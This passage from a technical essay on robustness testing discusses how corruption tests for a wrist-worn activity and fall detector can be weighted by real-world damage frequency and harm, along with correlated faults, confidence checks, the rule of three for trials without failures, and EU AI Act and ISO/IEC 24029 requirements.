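Anyone choosing by the artificial results would have picked the worse model for all four real conditions. However, He and colleagues point out that the scenes and questions also differ between the two sets. The reversal is about the same size in rain, snow, darkness and fog, which suggests a common cause, such as the source of the videos or the way people wrote the questions. Testing both models on clear-weather videos from the same real sources would help settle this. If Cosmos-Reason2 also did better on those, the reversal would have little to do with visual damage.

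Their training experiments avoid part of this problem because they compare versions of one model. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the artificial videos raised its accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%. However, two training settings produced almost the same accuracy on artificial videos, 87.3% and 87.4%, but 81.8% and 75.0% on real ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy on artificial videos would have had no reason to choose the better setting.

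### What explains the disagreement

The studies correlate different quantities, and raw accuracy scores agree more easily than effective robustness does.

Some artificial corruptions also leave out what makes a real condition difficult. Thomas and colleagues note that a uniform change in brightness and contrast lacks the headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure and motion blur of a real evening. Hasan and Peng checked the appearance of artificial weather, but that is not enough to rule out such omissions. Natural datasets change too much, since the place, the camera and the people vary along with the damage.

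All of this evidence comes from cameras. Results from artificially masking a wristband signal may carry over to real use better than results from artificial weather, because software can copy the exact pattern of a real packet loss. Jitter tests are less promising, because independent Gaussian noise doesn't closely resemble the noise from a loose strap.

The wristband's developers could run a cleaner comparison than any of the camera studies by using the paired recordings suggested earlier, from a loose band and a firm one on the same arm. They would add jitter of the measured strength to the firm band's recording, then check whether several encoders rank in the same order on that recording as on the loose band's, and lose similar amounts of accuracy. The bands' positions would still differ slightly, but swapping the bands halfway through would show how much this matters.

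### Weighting a response curve by how often damage occurs

Even if the damage in a corruption test is perfectly realistic, the test can't give a failure rate without an estimate of how often that damage occurs in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. Fault-finding deliberately favours difficult cases, as when a corruption test applies severe damage to as many windows as light damage.

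Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

Fault-finding results can still support an estimate if each one counts in proportion to how often its condition occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into cells and calculate

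failure probability = sum over cells of (frequency of the cell × error rate in the cell).

They demonstrate this on points in a square, which they cut into 62,500 cells. A wristband window has 1,500 numbers, and cutting each range just in half would give more than 10^450 cells. The severity tiers can serve as a much coarser set of cells. Here are two invented models and an invented operational profile:

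| | Clean | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of windows in use | 90% | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy of model A | 95% | 93% | 85% | 55% |
| Accuracy of model B | 93% | 92.5% | 90% | 75% |

The expected accuracies in use are

- A: 0.90 × 95 + 0.07 × 93 + 0.025 × 85 + 0.005 × 55 = 94.4%,
- B: 0.90 × 93 + 0.07 × 92.5 + 0.025 × 90 + 0.005 × 75 = 92.8%.

Model B scores much higher in the plain average of the three damaged tiers, at 85.8% against 77.7%, but that average gives severe damage a weight of one third even though only one window in 200 is severely damaged.

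The ranking depends on the profile and would reverse if enough windows moved from clean to severe. For every percentage point of windows that moves, A loses 0.40 points of accuracy and B loses 0.18, so A's lead shrinks by 0.22 points. The lead is 1.61 points, so it disappears after about 7.3 percentage points have moved, when severe windows make up about 7.8% of the total. If the severe share estimated from packet logs is between 0.2% and 3%, the maker can choose A without measuring the share more precisely.

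One wearer's profile can differ greatly from the average. For a builder who uses vibrating tools, severe windows might make up 15% of the total, again replacing clean ones. A would then score 88.6% and B 90.2%.

The calculation has several ways of going wrong:

- **Unrepresentative recordings.** Zhao and colleagues assume that the data reflect real use, but note that developers often balance their classes. If the test recordings contain equal amounts of sitting and running, the profile needs a frequency for each activity at each severity.
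- **Double counting.** Recordings from everyday life already contain some lost samples and noise. If the developers call these recordings clean and then add a share for light damage, they count the same damage twice.
- **Unclear units.** *Timesynth*, a study of models for biosignals, advises choosing an architecture to suit the expected noise, because PatchTST led under mild noise and MICN held up better under severe noise. But *Timesynth* (2026) labels an SNR of 0 as mild and an SNR of 6 as severe. If those numbers are decibels, the labels are backwards, and a developer who followed them could pick the wrong model.

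Developers who average the curve before they know the profile can also miss a change in ranking. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows this for image classifiers at seven levels of contrast.

### Weighting errors by harm

Expected accuracy treats every error alike. Zhao and colleagues use traffic lights to show why that can be wrong, since mistaking a red light for green is dangerous while other mix-ups mostly affect performance. To allow for this, each term in the sum needs another factor:

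expected harm = sum of (frequency × error rate × harm per error).

Suppose the wristband also detects falls, and in half of them the impact shifts the strap and severely damages the input. In the other half, the input is clean. If the accuracies in the table applied to falls, A would detect 75% of them and B 84%. B would therefore be the better fall detector, but A would still be the better activity tracker because falls are too rare to have much effect on overall accuracy.

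In one million windows, or about 116 days of continuous wear, A makes 55,900 ordinary errors and B makes 72,000. If a frail wearer falls four times in that period, A misses 1 fall on average and B misses 0.64. B thus misses 0.36 fewer falls but makes 16,100 more ordinary errors, so it is preferable if one missed fall is worse than about 45,000 wrongly labelled windows. That may well be true, since a wrong label might only record ten seconds of walking as cycling, but it would not be true if each error set off a false alarm.

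The same conflict appears in real models tested on He and colleagues' questions about driving. Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall, 85.4% to 83.2%, but scored lower on the most basic questions, 86.7% to 89.5%, which had the highest average rating for relevance to safety. Another language model produced the ratings, so they are a rough guide to harm at best.

### Faults that nobody modelled

A corruption test covers only the faults its developers chose to include, and one formula often represents several of them. *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (2026) adds Gaussian noise at five signal-to-noise ratios to represent electronic and thermal noise, rounding, soft tissue movement and poor attachment. But soft tissue and a loose band move with the arm, so the errors they cause resemble the movement the sensor is meant to measure.

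Recorded faults are better evidence than unusual distortions like those in LAION-C, which don't solve this problem. The wristband's maker could collect raw data from returned devices and from customers who report strange results, and add each new kind of fault to the test.

A field trial can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Volunteers would wear the band for several weeks while a second device or a diary recorded what they were doing. Without that record to check against, the trial would find only the failures that are obvious from the band's own output.

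### Faults that last or occur together

In the profile above, 0.5% of windows are severely damaged. That could mean seven minutes of severe damage a day for every wearer, or one wearer in 200 whose band is always faulty. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, model A is right only 55% of the time for that wearer.

Lasting faults also reduce the benefit of combining several windows. Suppose each window has a 15% chance of error and the product takes a majority vote over three. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong 6.1% of the time. If a fault affects all three windows in the same way, the vote is wrong 15% of the time. A test that draws a new mask for every window makes the errors close to independent, so it will make voting look more effective than it is under a lasting fault.

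In *CardioFusion-AI*, Krishnan et al. (2026) tested combinations of faults in two heart sensors, an ECG and an optical pulse sensor. They used simulated signals with every pairing of four damage levels, from none to severe, and added two conditions in which one sensor was missing.

Such a grid shows what happens when both sensors fail, but not how often they fail together. If each sensor has severe damage 5% of the time and the faults are independent, both are bad 0.25% of the time. If the same arm movements disturb both sensors, both could be bad 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. Measuring the actual rate requires long, continuous recordings from both sensors. These would also show how long each fault lasts, so the developers could use realistic fault durations in the test.

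### Worst-case inputs

An encoder that withstands random jitter may still fail under a deliberately chosen perturbation, as the earlier linear example showed. Someone who gets an insurance discount for exercise might have a reason to look for one.

A deliberate search for damaging inputs within a stated budget would help, as would a mathematical proof that none exist. A search that finds none is weaker evidence than a proof because a better search might succeed. Proofs usually cover only small changes around particular inputs, so they can't replace a search over larger changes.

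### New users, devices and software

A result applies to the system version and the people the developers tested. Zhao recommends including in every reliability claim the version, the conditions of use the claim covers and the changes that would require a new assessment.

Some of those changes don't alter the encoder. If a firmware update fills gaps with zeros instead of interpolating, the old masking curve no longer applies. If a new accelerometer records only up to 4 g, it will clip acceleration peaks during running that the old one captured. In both cases, the developers can repeat the corruption test. For a new group of customers, such as people who use walking frames, they need new recordings because corrupting existing ones won't reproduce those customers' movements.

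Monitoring can show when a new assessment is due. The maker could track the share of missing samples, the reading at rest and the mix of predicted activities for each model and firmware version. Without clean copies the software can't compute drift, but it can compare the average representation with the average from the original trial. A change could be due to a fault, new users or the arrival of summer. The maker would need some labelled recordings to find out whether accuracy has changed.

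### Whether the system notices bad input

A wrong answer does less harm if the system reports that its input is unreliable. Thomas and colleagues compared the two learned programs with ORB-SLAM2, an older program that matches distinctive points between frames. Under the simple image corruptions, ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 attempts. The learned programs always returned a path, but often with an error above 100 metres. A car can switch to another sensor when it receives no position, but it may act on a wrong position.

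The learned programs calculate confidence weights for the points they match. Training adjusted these weights to improve the estimated path, not to give the probability that the path is right. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes a similar problem in classifiers, which often remain highly confident in their errors on corrupted images when trained only on clean data. A system can also fail without an obvious sign, as the seizure detectors did when slow contact noise suppressed both their detections and their false alarms.

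A corruption test can include a confidence check with little extra work. At each severity, the developers take the windows where the classifier's confidence is about 90% and calculate the share it classifies correctly. If that share is 90% on clean windows but 60% under severe jitter, a confidence threshold chosen on clean data will let too many errors through.

Simple checks on the raw signal may work better for some faults. Software can count missing samples, look for clipped peaks and check that the reading at rest is close to 1 g. If such checks caught every severe window and the device then gave no answer, A's accuracy on the remaining windows would rise only from 94.4% to 94.6%, but A would give 22 or 23 fewer wrong answers in every 10,000 windows. B would give 12 or 13 fewer, so it would lose much of its advantage under severe damage. Withholding answers would help an activity log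 more than a fall detector, because a wearer who falls while the device gives no answer still gets no help.

### What a trial without failures shows

If a field trial ends without a serious failure, the rule of three can be used to estimate how likely one could still be. When an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ n, provided n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credited it to Hanley.

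The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n if each trial fails with probability p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05) ÷ n, or 2.996 ÷ n.

| Falls in the trial, none missed | Upper 95% limit on the share missed |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single missed fall raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6% for 300 falls.

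The rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. If 30 volunteers each fall ten times and the results have a correlation of 0.2 within each person, the earlier formula for grouped data gives a factor of 2.8. The 300 falls are then equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 2.8%. Unrepresentative trials are harder to correct for. Young volunteers who drop onto a mat may fall quite differently from an 80-year-old on a staircase, and staging more falls would not remove that difference.

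*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For 300 independent falls, the limit doubles to 2% if the trial's records would reveal only half of the missed falls.

The rule can also set the size of a trial in advance. Zhao's hypothetical requirement for a customer-support system is 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Meeting it takes about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure. A requirement of one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 conversations, so developers of very reliable systems usually need other evidence too, such as an analysis of the design and its backup systems.

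### Legal requirements and standards

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). An ordinary activity tracker would probably not count as high-risk, but a fall detector sold as a medical device might. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

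Article 15 calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't name any corruption, severity level or pass mark. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, separately from ordinary faults, so a corruption test addresses only part of the article. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide lists recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions among the ways to demonstrate compliance. A graded corruption test fits that description, but because the Act emphasizes the whole system and its lifecycle, a test of a frozen encoder could be only part of the evidence.

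These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason was that technical standards were late. To help with those standards, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the Act's legal terms to those that machine-learning researchers use.

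The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For the wristband, a proof might show that no error below 0.01 g per sample can change the predicted activity for a given window. The graded tests described here are statistical and empirical. The developers would still have to choose the faults, the severity levels and the acceptable failure rate, and justify these choices for their device and users.
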